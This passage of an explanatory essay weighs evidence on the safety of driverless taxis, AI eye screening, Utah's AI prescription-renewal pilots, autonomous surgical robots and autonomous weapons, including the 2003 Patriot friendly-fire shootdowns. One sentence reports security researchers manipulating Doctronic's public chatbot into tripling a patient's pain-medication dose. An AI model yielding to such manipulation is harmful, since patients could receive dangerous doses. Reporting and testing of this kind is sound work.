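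Waymo's crash rate also depends on its remote staff, whom the cars ask for help in confusing situations. It reflects their wrong answers too, such as the reply about the school bus in Austin. Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. If the company later gives each worker many more cars to help, its past crash rate may no longer be a good guide to its safety.

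Rare mass failures are the hardest limit to deal with. Waymo's cars have avoided an estimated 55 serious crashes in all their driving so far. One fleet-wide fault that caused 55 serious crashes in a morning would cancel that benefit, and no one could predict it from the earlier crash rate. The San Francisco power cut showed that many of the cars can stop working at the same time.

### Companies that publish less

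Federal rules require American operators to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Crash counts are almost impossible to interpret without mileage. Zoox, which operates in Las Vegas, reported five crashes with injuries between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, including those involving cars with a safety driver. Five such crashes would be expected over about 7.5 million miles at Waymo's injury rate, or 1.3 million at the human benchmark rate. Depending on how far its cars drove, Zoox could therefore be as safe as Waymo or no safer than a human driver.

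Tesla reported two injury crashes involving its Austin robotaxis in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, according to Understanding AI. By the rule of three, about 920,000 miles without an injury would show that its cars are no worse than Waymo's human benchmark for Austin. Tesla could probably settle whether they meet that benchmark by publishing its mileage. It removes crash descriptions from its reports, so outsiders cannot tell who made the mistake.

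May Mobility, which runs small services in several cities, reported two injury crashes in the same period. In one, the safety driver fell asleep with his hand on the steering wheel. His hand kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant.

Cruise's record is a good reason not to assume that all driverless cars perform like Waymo's. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was once Waymo's main competitor. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked and stopped on top of her, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The IIHS researchers judged that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes might have been worth reporting to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. The two companies drove in different places and years, so the difference doesn't prove that Cruise's cars were worse.

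Comparing how often cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often they are hit from behind requires no mileage data. Every ordinary rear-end crash involves one vehicle hitting another, so human drivers as a group hit and are hit equally often. Jang found that driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead only about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. Excluding Waymo, the dominant operator, the ratio was about one to seven, though with so few crashes it could be nearly one to two. Other companies' cars therefore also seem to be good at not hitting the vehicle ahead, but this comparison cannot show how often they crash.

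Even less is known about Chinese services. Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, a similar scale to Waymo's. The Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove people's posts about robotaxi problems. One large failure did become public in early April 2026, when Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed. At Waymo's rate, 118 million miles would produce about 79 crashes with injuries, but outsiders cannot tell whether Apollo Go had fewer or several times as many.

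## Autonomous diagnosis, prescribing and surgery

When a driverless car makes a serious mistake, someone may be hurt within a second or two. With medical errors, the delay before harm varies much more. If a screening program misses early eye disease, someone may still have months or years to find it. A wrong prescription can do harm within days, and a surgical robot that cuts the wrong vessel does harm at once. Slower harm gives other people more chance to correct the machine's mistake, so a failure rate that is tolerable in screening could be disastrous in surgery.

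### Eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, affects about 30% of people with diabetes and can blind them if untreated. Screening programmes photograph the retina to look for damage. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised the first system to detect the damage without a doctor interpreting the photographs.

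The trial behind that decision involved 900 patients in primary care, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician. The system flagged 87.2% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity).

The number of errors this produces depends on how common the disease is. In England, 12.2% of people screened have retinopathy serious enough to refer. The table applies the trial's accuracy to that rate and to a hypothetical clinic where a quarter of patients have the disease.

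| Per 1,000 patients | 12.2% have the disease | 25% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 106 | 218 |
| Missed | 16 | 32 |
| Falsely flagged | 82 | 70 |
| Correctly cleared | 796 | 680 |

At the English rate, the system misses about one in eight of the patients who need referral, and 44% of those it flags don't need it. Nobody would accept a car that missed one pedestrian in eight. In screening, though, a false alarm usually costs the patient an eye examination, and a patient whom the system misses can be caught at the next screening, when the damage may be easier to see. (The second chance is worth less than it seems. If the errors were independent, the system would miss only 1.6% of cases twice running, but a program that overlooks an unusual pattern of damage once may well overlook it again.)

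The alternative to AI screening is often no examination. Fewer than two-thirds of American adults with diabetes keep up with recommended eye screening. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, everyone offered AI screening at their clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. At that attendance rate, even a perfect specialist would find only 22% of the patients with disease. An AI system with 87.2% sensitivity would get more of them to a specialist if just over a quarter of the patients it flagged made the visit. This comparison is rough because the sensitivity figure comes from a different group of patients.

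Accuracy also varies widely between products. An English study tested eight systems on 201,438 routine screenings. The systems detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, while human graders doing the first reading detected 96.4%. They detected between 83.7% and 98.7% of all cases needing referral. The English programme requires its human graders to exceed 85%, so at least one system would have failed the human standard. The systems also flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy.

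In an earlier, less encouraging American comparison, seven unnamed algorithms tested on images from 23,724 veterans had sensitivities between 51% and 86%, and one detected only 74% of proliferative cases. The two studies used different systems and patients, so the difference in their results doesn't show how much the technology improved. Together they suggest that a hospital should use its own patients' photographs to test the product it intends to buy, before anyone relies on the results.

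Poor photographs cause another kind of failure. In a Thai screening programme, a system rejected between 8% and 39% of images for low quality, often because of bad lighting. Like a car that pulls over, the system failed at its task without directly hurting anyone. But a patient who has to travel to another clinic for an examination may never go.

The researchers who evaluated these systems for England envisaged a more limited role than the American one. People would grade every photograph the software flagged and a proportion of those it cleared. Of the 2.2 million people screened each year, the best of the eight systems would clear about 1.7 million. If graders checked a random 10% of those people, they would check 170,000 a year and could find about 17 examples of a fault that affected one cleared patient in 10,000. Checking a sample works well here because the programme is large and most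 patients whose disease is found late can still be treated.

### Prescribing in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system renew prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot. The state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing laws as long as the company keeps to a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The contract lasts 12 months from its signing in October 2025, and the company may request one extension of up to a year.

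Patients confirm their identity and photograph their pill bottle, and the system checks the prescription against a pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or renew prescriptions for controlled substances.

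The contract lists 192 drugs, one of which the state later removed. The drugs range from vitamin E to apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and flecainide, which controls heart rhythm. A single target failure rate makes little sense for such a list. Wrongly renewing vitamin E will rarely matter, but wrongly renewing apixaban for a patient who has started to bleed could kill them. Wrongly refusing apixaban is also dangerous, because the patient could have a stroke. Making the system refuse more often is therefore not enough to make it safe.

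A second company, Nolla Health, started a pilot in September 2026 in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot covers only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, excludes severe acne, and lets the system choose only from treatments approved in advance. An unsuitable acne cream is much less dangerous than an unsuitable blood thinner, even if starting a treatment sounds riskier than continuing one. Both pilots reduce doctors' review in stages.

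| Doctors' review | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Daily, for 500 patients |
| Of a sample only | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | A sample, weekly |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's second phase as checking only 10% of cases, which would be a much weaker check than the contract requires.

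These stages can reveal common errors but not rare ones. The system approves about 72% of requests, so if each patient makes one request, the first 250 patients produce about 180 renewals. Finding no dangerous renewals among them would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 60. Finding none after all 1,250 patients would lower that bound to about one in 300. A system that made one dangerous renewal in 1,000 would still have about a 40% chance of making none during both phases. If it then handled 10,000 renewals a month, it would make about ten dangerous ones. The monthly sample would include, on average, at most one of these, and the reviewing doctor would still have to recognise it.

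#### The early data

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. For every 100 requests, the system recommended renewal in 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all the recommended renewals. The doctors judged that the system didn't need to pass on 31% of the cases it did, or about nine in every 100 requests.

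According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for its medical board, reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other, and the disagreements generally involved mild risks. Agreement between human reviewers is a sensible benchmark, and the result is promising, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

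The 97% figure is also more lenient than it looks. Suppose each doctor, working independently, would accept half of all unsafe renewals. If a second doctor reviews only those the first questioned, at least one of them will accept 75% of the unsafe renewals. The first doctor's 91% is a better guide, though it also measures agreement rather than safety. Doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention one, the AI and the doctor would probably make the same mistake.

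Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more of the cases it now refers to doctors. But for each case it refers unnecessarily, it refers about two that doctors agree they should see. A change that lets it approve the unnecessary referrals could also let it approve some of the cases doctors should see, and the agreement rates from the first five months would no longer describe the system. The state seems aware of this. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as saying that overcaution is welcome in a new system and that it is in no hurry to reduce that caution. The article also reports a warning from Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, that once a system is accepted, its maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it faced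 at first.

#### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that they had heard about the pilot only after it started.

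The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor still approved every renewal, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. They invited the board to help review the data.

The reply holds only for the first phase. With a doctor approving everything, the pilot was probably about as safe as an ordinary telephone refill service, and stopping it would have ended the collection of data both sides needed. But the board's medical argument was about renewals without a doctor's judgement, which the later phases would introduce. A better compromise might have been to let the first phase continue and give the board a formal say in whether the second could begin.

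The board may also have compared the AI with an ideal doctor. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. If so, a system that asks every patient about side effects could be more careful than current practice. But a patient's own doctor usually has the medical record, which may show failing kidneys that the patient doesn't know about. In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 6, 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether to make access to such records a condition of the pilot, and the state's later slides for the board list improved record requirements among the changes.

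Other doctors' groups share some of the board's concerns. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board's chair urging strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that security researchers had already manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication, though Utah's version has some separate safeguards.

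It is also unclear who should regulate the system. American states license doctors, while the FDA regulates medical devices, and Doctronic's executives consider their system part of medical practice. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that they would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In early July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

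### Surgery

A surgeon who sees a robot about to cut the wrong vessel may have less than a second to stop it. Nobody can undo the cut afterwards the way a pharmacist can review and cancel a prescription renewal. An autonomous surgical robot therefore has to be more reliable than a screening program before it operates on its first patient.

In the best-known recent experiment, *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot at Johns Hopkins University on part of a gallbladder removal, using pig gallbladders outside the body. The robot had to find the duct and artery attached to the gallbladder, close them with clips and cut them, which took 17 steps. It had learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. One neural network generated plain-language instructions for what to do next, and a second converted them into movements. When a movement went wrong, such as a gripper missing the duct,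 the first network could issue a correction. The robot completed all eight operations without human help, though more slowly than a surgeon would.

That is an impressive demonstration, but eight successes are very little evidence of reliability. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula behind it, (1 − p)^8 = 0.05, gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 31% for the robot's failure rate p. A robot that failed one time in ten would have a 43% chance of completing eight operations in a row.

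The number of steps makes high reliability harder to achieve. If each of the 17 steps went irrecoverably wrong once in 100 attempts, independently of the others, about 16% of operations would fail. The usual estimate is that surgeons seriously injure a bile duct in about three of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. For a robot to match that rate over 17 steps, each step could cause such an injury only about once in 5,700 attempts. The ability to correct mistakes is therefore very important. A robot whose gripper often misses can still be safe if it notices and tries again, but it can't undo a cut through the wrong duct.

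Showing that the robot matches this rate would take about 1,000 operations without an injury. Researchers could do many of these on bench tissue, but the results would apply only to bench conditions, because the tissue doesn't bleed, move with a patient's breathing or have scars from earlier operations. Kim and colleagues changed the tissue's appearance with a blood-like dye, which is a useful test of distribution shift but much milder than real bleeding.

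Work on living animals has begun with simpler jobs. *Surgical embodied intelligence for generalized task autonomy in laparoscopic robot-assisted surgery* (Long, Lin and colleagues, Chinese University of Hong Kong, 2025) describes a robot that learned in simulation and then carried out assisting tasks, such as picking up gauze, in a live pig. Starting with such tasks is sensible because a robot that drops gauze can pick it up again.

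Researchers have already tested a more limited form of autonomy on patients in a randomised trial. In an operation called Aquablation, a surgeon marks on an ultrasound image which part of an enlarged prostate to remove, and a machine then removes it with a jet of water. Gilling, Barber and colleagues (2018), in *WATER*, compared this with the standard operation in 181 men. Within three months, 26% of the men treated by the machine had one of the complications the trial counted, compared with 42% of the others. The machine follows the surgeon's plan and doesn't identify the edge of the prostate itself, so the trial provides little evidence about robots like SRT-H. But it shows that researchers can test automated cutting in randomised trials, as they do with drugs.

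An operating theatre is in some ways an easier place for an autonomous system than a road, because staff choose the patient, control the lighting and can have a surgeon ready at the table. In most steps the robot can also stop and wait, which gives the surgeon time to understand the problem before taking over. The danger comes when waiting does harm, as when an artery is already bleeding. A hospital could therefore let a robot do the steps where it can safely pause and leave the others to the surgeon, at least until the robot has a long track record.

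### Whether patients do better

Most medical AI on the market assists doctors rather than acting alone, but even for this kind there is little evidence of how it affects patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025, and could link only 34 of the 1,357 to registered trials. Twelve had posted results, and three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. They found registered trials for three of the 1,059 radiology devices.

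Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another indirect result, and only nine had more than 500 participants. Small trials can seldom detect a change in deaths. If a program reduced the death rate among some hospital patients from 10% to 9%, a trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Companies have little reason to pay for trials of that size. Most devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), which requires a maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The existing product may have reached the market the same way. A new drug, by contrast, needs clinical trials showing that it is safe and effective.

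"Three" should probably be read as "at least three". The researchers found registrations through links in the FDA's device summaries, so they could easily have missed trials that began after a device was authorised. Some devices may not need an outcome trial. A program that measures the volume of a heart chamber as accurately as a technician, but faster, is unlikely to change how long patients live. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that a lack of published trials doesn't prove that the FDA's oversight is poor, since the agency has other ways of monitoring devices, some of them not public.

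The 2018 eye-screening trial would not count as one of the three, because it measured accuracy and not whether patients kept their sight. The case for eye screening is still fairly strong. England's programme, which uses human graders, has run since 2003, and by 2009–10 retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults, for the first time in at least five decades. If photographs lead to treatment that saves sight, a machine that reads them as well as a person should save sight too, provided the patients it flags get treated. A program that predicts which patients will deteriorate has no such well-tested link to better outcomes, because its value depends on what doctors do with the warning.

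Utah's pilots have no comparison group, so they can't show whether patients fare better or worse than they would without the AI. Doctronic justifies its system partly by the harm that occurs when people run out of medicine, but agreement between doctors and software is not evidence that fewer people run out. Utah could measure the system's effect on patients fairly easily by randomly assigning people who request a renewal to the AI or a doctor, then comparing missed doses, emergency visits and hospital admissions over the next six months. The early data are too limited to replace such a trial, but they seem good enough to justify one.

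### What randomisation adds

A randomised trial deals with several problems that make driverless-car statistics hard to interpret. Patients are assigned to the AI at random, so the two groups face much the same risks, and researchers don't have to adjust for differences in danger as they do when comparing cars driven in different parts of a city. The trial also measures how well clinicians and the AI perform together in normal use, including the effect of any automation bias. The Swedish mammography trial shows that such trials can be run on a large scale in medicine.

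Surgery could meet the same standard in time. A trial would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a robot doubled the rate of bile duct injuries from three to six per 1,000. That is expensive but possible for an operation as common as gallbladder removal. Starting with a trial that large would be unethical, because a dangerous robot could injure many people before the trial ended. Researchers would first have to test the robot on animals, then on small, closely supervised groups of patients, and stop if injuries began to mount.

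Randomised trials are slow and poor at detecting the rarest failures. A trial that follows patients for two years tests software that is at least two years old when the results appear, and the maker may have replaced it several times by then. A successful trial also would not rule out a later update that made every copy of a prescribing system overlook the same drug interaction, so hospitals and regulators would need to keep monitoring for such errors.

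Driverless taxis could have randomised trials too, at least for injuries. A ride-hailing app that offered both kinds of car could randomly assign willing passengers to one or the other. Each group would need to travel five million miles, which is only about a million five-mile rides. At the rates in Waymo's data, that would produce about 19 injury crashes with human drivers and three with driverless cars, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Pedestrians and other drivers could not opt out, but they already share the road with both kinds of car. Deaths are too rare for a trial of this size, so evidence about them would still have to come from hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary service.

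An army can compare two weapons systems on a test range, but it cannot randomly assign them to real battles. Medicine has the best opportunity of the three fields to find out whether its autonomous systems help or harm people, so it is harder to excuse how few devices anyone has tested in randomized trials.

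## Autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose latest published text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Other countries use other definitions, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on one. Weapons that meet the American definition are not new. An army psychologist writing for the think tank CNAS (2017) describes Patriot, an air defence system he first worked on in the late 1970s, as one of the first American weapons to use lethal autonomy in combat.

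### Why failures are hard to count

Unlike pedestrians near a driverless car, an enemy has good reason to make an autonomous weapon hit the wrong thing. Suppose a classifier mistakes one lorry in 10,000 for a rocket launcher because of an unusual arrangement of pipes on the roof. An enemy who discovers this can strap pipes in the same arrangement to every ambulance in a town. The classifier would then mistake nearly all of them for rocket launchers, although its software hasn't changed. A failure rate measured on a test range therefore holds only if the enemy behaves like the one in the test.

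Adversaries may want an autonomous weapon to kill civilians. In a letter to the defense secretary, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned that an incident with such a weapon could lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces. Adversaries might therefore manipulate the weapon to provoke one.

Unlike a taxi company, which can test its cars on the streets where customers will ride, an army also cannot test its weapons in the conditions of the next war. It may not know which country it will fight in, what vehicles the enemy will drive or how many civilians will have fled.

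Testers need the right answer for every case, but even with a complete recording of a battle, deciding which attacks were errors takes legal judgement, and competent lawyers can disagree. An attack on a soldier is lawful until he surrenders, and an attack on a lorry may become unlawful when a family shelters beside it, if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the military gain. To avoid some of this difficulty, the directive counts "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including civilian harm beyond what the law of war allows. But if a commander orders an attack on a school he has mistaken for a barracks, a weapon that destroys the school has arguably worked as intended.

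Outsiders rarely see the results. In 2023 the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Secrecy has a real purpose, because an enemy could use a table of failure rates by condition to create the conditions in which a weapon fails. But it also means that nobody outside the armed forces can check their claims about a weapon's reliability.

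### When most objects are civilian

As with face recognition in a crowd, even an accurate classifier flags mostly civilian vehicles when few of the vehicles it examines are military. Suppose a weapon's software flags 99% of military vehicles (its sensitivity) and ignores 99% of civilian ones (its specificity). The table shows the results for 100,000 vehicles.

| Share of vehicles that are military | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
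|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,500 | 500 | 1% |
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 8% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 91% |

The software is equally good in every row. To reduce the civilian share to 5% in the last row, it could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 19,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating that error rate would require testing the software on about 57,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. The result would apply only where civilians drive similar vehicles.

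A second sensor with the same accuracy would cut the false alarms in the last row from 999 to about ten if its errors were independent of the first sensor's. But a tarpaulin over a farmer's load of pipes may cause both sensors to give a false alarm.

Commanders can often do more by choosing where to switch the weapon on. An anti-ship missile released over a nearly empty stretch of sea, where half the vessels are warships, matches the top row of the table, but the same missile released near a fishing port may be close to the bottom row. The enemy can work against this by mixing with civilian traffic, which lowers the military share of vehicles and makes the military ones harder to recognise.

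### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. These incidents are unusually well documented because British and American officials both investigated.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. on March 23, 2003, when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* found that the software's criteria covered many kinds of missile used around the world and were too broad for Iraq. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired under their self-defence rules. If they had waited, the system would probably have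 reclassified the aircraft when its course changed.

Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. FlightGlobal reports that the equipment had probably lost power, though it appeared normal to the crew. It also reports that the missile battery was in "autonomous mode", which in air defence means that a unit is operating without its normal links to headquarters, not that the machine fires by itself. A person decided to shoot down the Tornado, relying on the machine's classification with little other information to check it against.

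In the second incident, on April 2, the software classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the crew had kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire. When they received an order to ready the launchers, the system was still in automatic mode, and it fired immediately.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed three weaknesses. The identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries received little information from other radars and could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine enemy missiles among about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

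That is a base-rate problem, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) were friendly fire. Those two errors amount to only about one in 20,000 friendly flights. Keeping friendly aircraft to 1% of engagements would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights.

*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an Army briefing after the incidents recommended running Patriot manually, marking out safe areas for friendly aircraft and avoiding batteries without links to headquarters. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It was right to include the displays and training, because a person had control in the Tornado case and automation bias can make a nominally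 manual system behave much like an automatic one.

### Repeated failure at machine speed

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre is more concerned about repeated mistakes than about a single one. A person who approves each attack will probably notice a fault after a shot or two. An autonomous weapon could repeat the mistake until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same software could be repeating it elsewhere.

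The number of wrong attacks a fault causes is roughly the number of weapons affected, multiplied by the rate at which each attacks wrong targets and the time it takes to stop them. Suppose a faulty update makes 200 armed drones each attack one wrong target a minute, and commanders need ten minutes to notice and call them off. The drones would make 2,000 wrong attacks. If requiring human approval would have limited the number to 20, such faults would have to be 100 times rarer in the automated force for the average harm to be the same.

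Engineers can limit this damage without making the software more accurate. If each drone carries two missiles, 200 drones can make at most 400 wrong attacks, and counting missiles is much easier than finding every fault in a neural network. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions.

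One of the main military reasons for autonomy is that a drone can keep fighting when the enemy jams its communications. But jamming can also prevent an operator from ordering the drone to stop if it makes mistakes. Limits on time, area and ammunition therefore need to be built into the weapon before launch.

The worst consequences may come from the other side's response. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, such as a malfunction that attacks a foreign ship, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately without realising that it is crossing its opponent's red line. They think that fighting at machine speed makes both more likely. If 20 drones sink a neighbouring country's patrol boats within a minute, its leaders will have little reason to believe that a software fault was the cause.

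### Nuclear launch

A system that could launch nuclear weapons by itself is the extreme case. If a mistaken launch would kill 100 million people, even a one-in-a-million chance of one each year would mean an average of 100 deaths a year. Showing by observation alone that the risk is that low would take three million years without a mistaken launch.

Dividing the problem into parts helps less than usual. If sensors produce a convincing false alarm once every ten years, the launch software would have to recognise all but one in 100,000 of them. To confirm that rate, testers would need about 300,000 realistic false alarms, and only a handful have occurred. They could simulate more, but only the kinds they had thought of.

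People cannot pass this test either. Nobody has launched a nuclear weapon by mistake in about 80 years, which by the rule of three shows only that the annual risk is below about 4%. The case for keeping people in charge therefore needs other evidence, and the best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In 1983 his satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more. His decision shows how general knowledge can expose an error that the system's designers did not foresee, although it doesn't prove that the next officer would be as sensible.

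Horowitz and colleagues see benefits from automation elsewhere in nuclear operations, where it could process warnings faster, pass on orders accurately and give leaders more time to think. An automatic launch system might also deter an attack by guaranteeing retaliation even if a country's leaders are killed. But a country with missile submarines that can survive an attack already has most of that benefit, so it would accept an unmeasurable risk of catastrophe for very little gain. Automatic launch seems the clearest case for withholding a system, even without evidence that its software is unreliable.

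*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a US Senate committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill proposed prohibiting AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee's bill would still allow it. A ban on launch decisions also would not remove the danger from automated warnings, because a president with ten minutes to respond to a false alarm would make the decision himself but base it mostly on the machine's output.

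### Missile defence

The best case for autonomous weapons is missile defence. A missile that flies at 1,000 metres per second and appears on radar 30 kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds. If ten arrive together, nobody can examine each one and approve a response. Without automatic fire, everyone on the targeted ship could die.

The error is also easier to control. Missiles move in ways that few civilian objects can, the defenders choose where to put the system, and its target has nobody on board. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Even if all nine engagements succeeded, the true miss rate could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence, but a defence that misses a quarter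 of incoming missiles is much better than none.

Defensive systems have a weak point because they share the sky with aircraft. Patriot's software misidentified both aircraft it shot down as missiles, and the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacker. A sensible policy would let crews switch to automatic fire under heavy missile attack and require manual control otherwise. In 2003, that would have meant manual control most of the time, since there were only nine missiles in 30 days.

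### Machines and frightened soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known case that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A soldier at a checkpoint who fears a bomb may shoot a family whose car approaches too fast. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until the threat is certain. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10% reported mistreating non-combatants.

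He claimed only that robots might eventually do better, not that they already could. The survey shows that the human benchmark is poor, but not how a machine would compare. That comparison requires figures on how often soldiers and machines attack the wrong people in the same conditions, and nobody has published any.

Much of the benefit may not require autonomy. A remotely operated robot at the checkpoint would also let its operator wait, because his own life is not at risk. But it needs a radio link and an operator for each robot, so the argument for autonomy has to rest on speed, jamming or cost as well as fear.

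Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", software that blocks attacks it judges unlawful. Using it first to restrain human soldiers would be much safer than starting with autonomous weapons, because a program that can only veto attacks cannot attack a school by mistake. A wrong veto could still get soldiers killed. Armed forces could compare the software's vetoes with the judgements of military lawyers for years before trusting software with a decision to fire.

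### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Before an American autonomous weapon enters formal development, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. A similar panel must approve it again before fielding. The second panel has to verify several things:

- Tests have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action.
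- Engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour.
- Operators understand its limits and can switch it off.
- Someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.
- Lawyers have reviewed it.

Any later change to the weapon needs further testing to check that it has not weakened critical safety features. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new senior review.

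The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and explains that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but doesn't state any. A single limit would make little sense for both a jammer and an armed drone. But without a limit for each weapon, the panel can approve almost any failure rate it considers acceptable.

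A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". The directive's text does not support this if "in the loop" means that a person approves each attack, because the weapons it covers can by definition attack without further human input.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised along with the directive's ambiguous terms. The review also does not apply to supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, as long as their targets are objects rather than people. That exception appears to cover Patriot's use in 2003, the best-documented case of an automated weapon killing the wrong people. Such systems still need testing, but the directive treats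 them as lower risk.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update this text within 90 days, by early September, and to review it annually afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

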